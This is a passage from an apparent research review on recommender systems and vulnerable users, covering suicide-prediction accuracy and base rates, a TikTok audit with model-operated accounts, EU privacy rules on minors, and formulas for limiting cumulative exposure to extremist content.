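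The experiment shows that the formula can reorder a list as intended, but not that the new list is safer for anyone, because the same language model ratings were used to rank the items and to measure success. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues also assume that some other system has already worked out how vulnerable each user is, which is probably the hardest part.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms for predicting suicide and self-harm, mostly from health records. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and correctly classified 91% to 95% of the others as low risk. The researchers conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening people or deciding whom to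 treat.

Suicide is so rare that most of an algorithm's predictions of it would be wrong. The review puts the annual rate in the general population at about 0.01%, or 100 people in a million. An algorithm that identified half of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would produce 50 correct flags and almost 50,000 false ones, so about 0.1% of its flags would be correct. If one person in 100,000 joined a violent group each year, an equally accurate algorithm for predicting who would join would be correct about once in 10,000 flags.

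A platform's task is easier in some ways. It could look for distress, which is far more common than suicide, and a false flag would change someone's feed rather than their medical treatment. But it would have to rely on behaviour that is hard to interpret. Someone who watches videos about depression may be in crisis, recovering, or caring for a relative.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested how TikTok responds to such signals. In January 2026 they ran 30 new accounts for a week. Half began with searches expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half with searches for help, such as "depression help". A language model then operated the accounts, which watched mental health videos for longer, skipped them, or treated all videos alike.

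The videos the accounts watched affected their feeds much more than their earlier searches did. Mental health videos filled about 45% of the feed when accounts watched them for longer, and 11% to 20% otherwise. Searching for help brought more supportive videos, but every group received some potentially harmful ones, including videos about suicide and self-harm.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search about mental health has a lasting effect on the feed. The evidence is incomplete because the study had no comparison accounts that searched for something else, so it cannot show how many mental health videos TikTok would have recommended anyway. The video labels were also only moderately accurate, particularly for harmful videos.

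Even an accurate vulnerability score raises privacy problems. It amounts to a guess about someone's mental health, and a platform that trains its recommender on engagement could use it to keep that person watching. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) says platforms must balance children's safety against the privacy of all internet users, including children.

The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), show how strict the conditions could be. Under them, a platform checking whether a user is above a certain age must never store the data or use them for another purpose, and should choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. A vulnerability score would be harder to reconcile with these rules. A platform may need to check age only once, but the recommender would have to keep updating the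 score and use it for every recommendation.

Platforms can avoid some of this by protecting everyone equally. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the guidelines also ask platforms to change their recommenders so that children are less likely to get stuck in rabbit holes of specific content. Platforms could cap how much of one sensitive subject a feed contains without needing a diagnosis. Users can also say what they want to avoid, and *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) provides data for building recommenders that reduce unwanted exposure.

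### Memory and a model of the user

To count harm that builds up, the recommender needs a record of each person's exposure that lasts longer than a week. A simple one is

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t + n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of extremist items the person saw in week $t$, and $m$ is a running total that fades by a tenth each week. Someone who sees two items every week never breaks a limit of three a week, but their total climbs towards 20. A limit of 10 on the total would catch this in the seventh week. The company would have to choose how quickly the total fades, and nobody has measured how long the influence of an extremist video lasts.

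The record can also determine what the app may show next. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a limit on total cost into a limit on each action, based partly on the remaining budget and time. If a user has 1 unit of budget and 100 recommendations left, a simple rule would cap each recommendation's predicted cost at 0.01.

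Memory of extremist items does not help when no single item is harmful. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who suffer after-effects from long sessions, whatever they watched. One part of the recommender earns rewards when users accept its suggestions, and the other when users stay away. This design reduced addictive use compared with a recommender built only for engagement, but many users eventually left the platform. Letting both parts learn from every interaction made moderate use more stable. The simulation could measure this harm only because its designers had specified the effects of long sessions on users.

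Researchers do not agree on the equivalent rule for extremist content. Chee and colleagues assume that people move towards what they watch, so moderate videos would draw someone away from extremism. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed in their simulation that posts from the opposing side make partisans more loyal to their own. If that also holds for people drawn to extremism, moderate videos could push them further towards it. A policy that stays within a limit on future harm under one assumption could exceed it under the other.

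A randomised experiment could help to settle this, but it would need more than the platform's own logs, which do not record what people choose elsewhere. Researchers could ask volunteers to install a browser extension, as in the 2020 study of YouTube. Only about 70 people in that study watched any extremist channel, so testing whether a different feed changes what such people look for would require a much larger panel.
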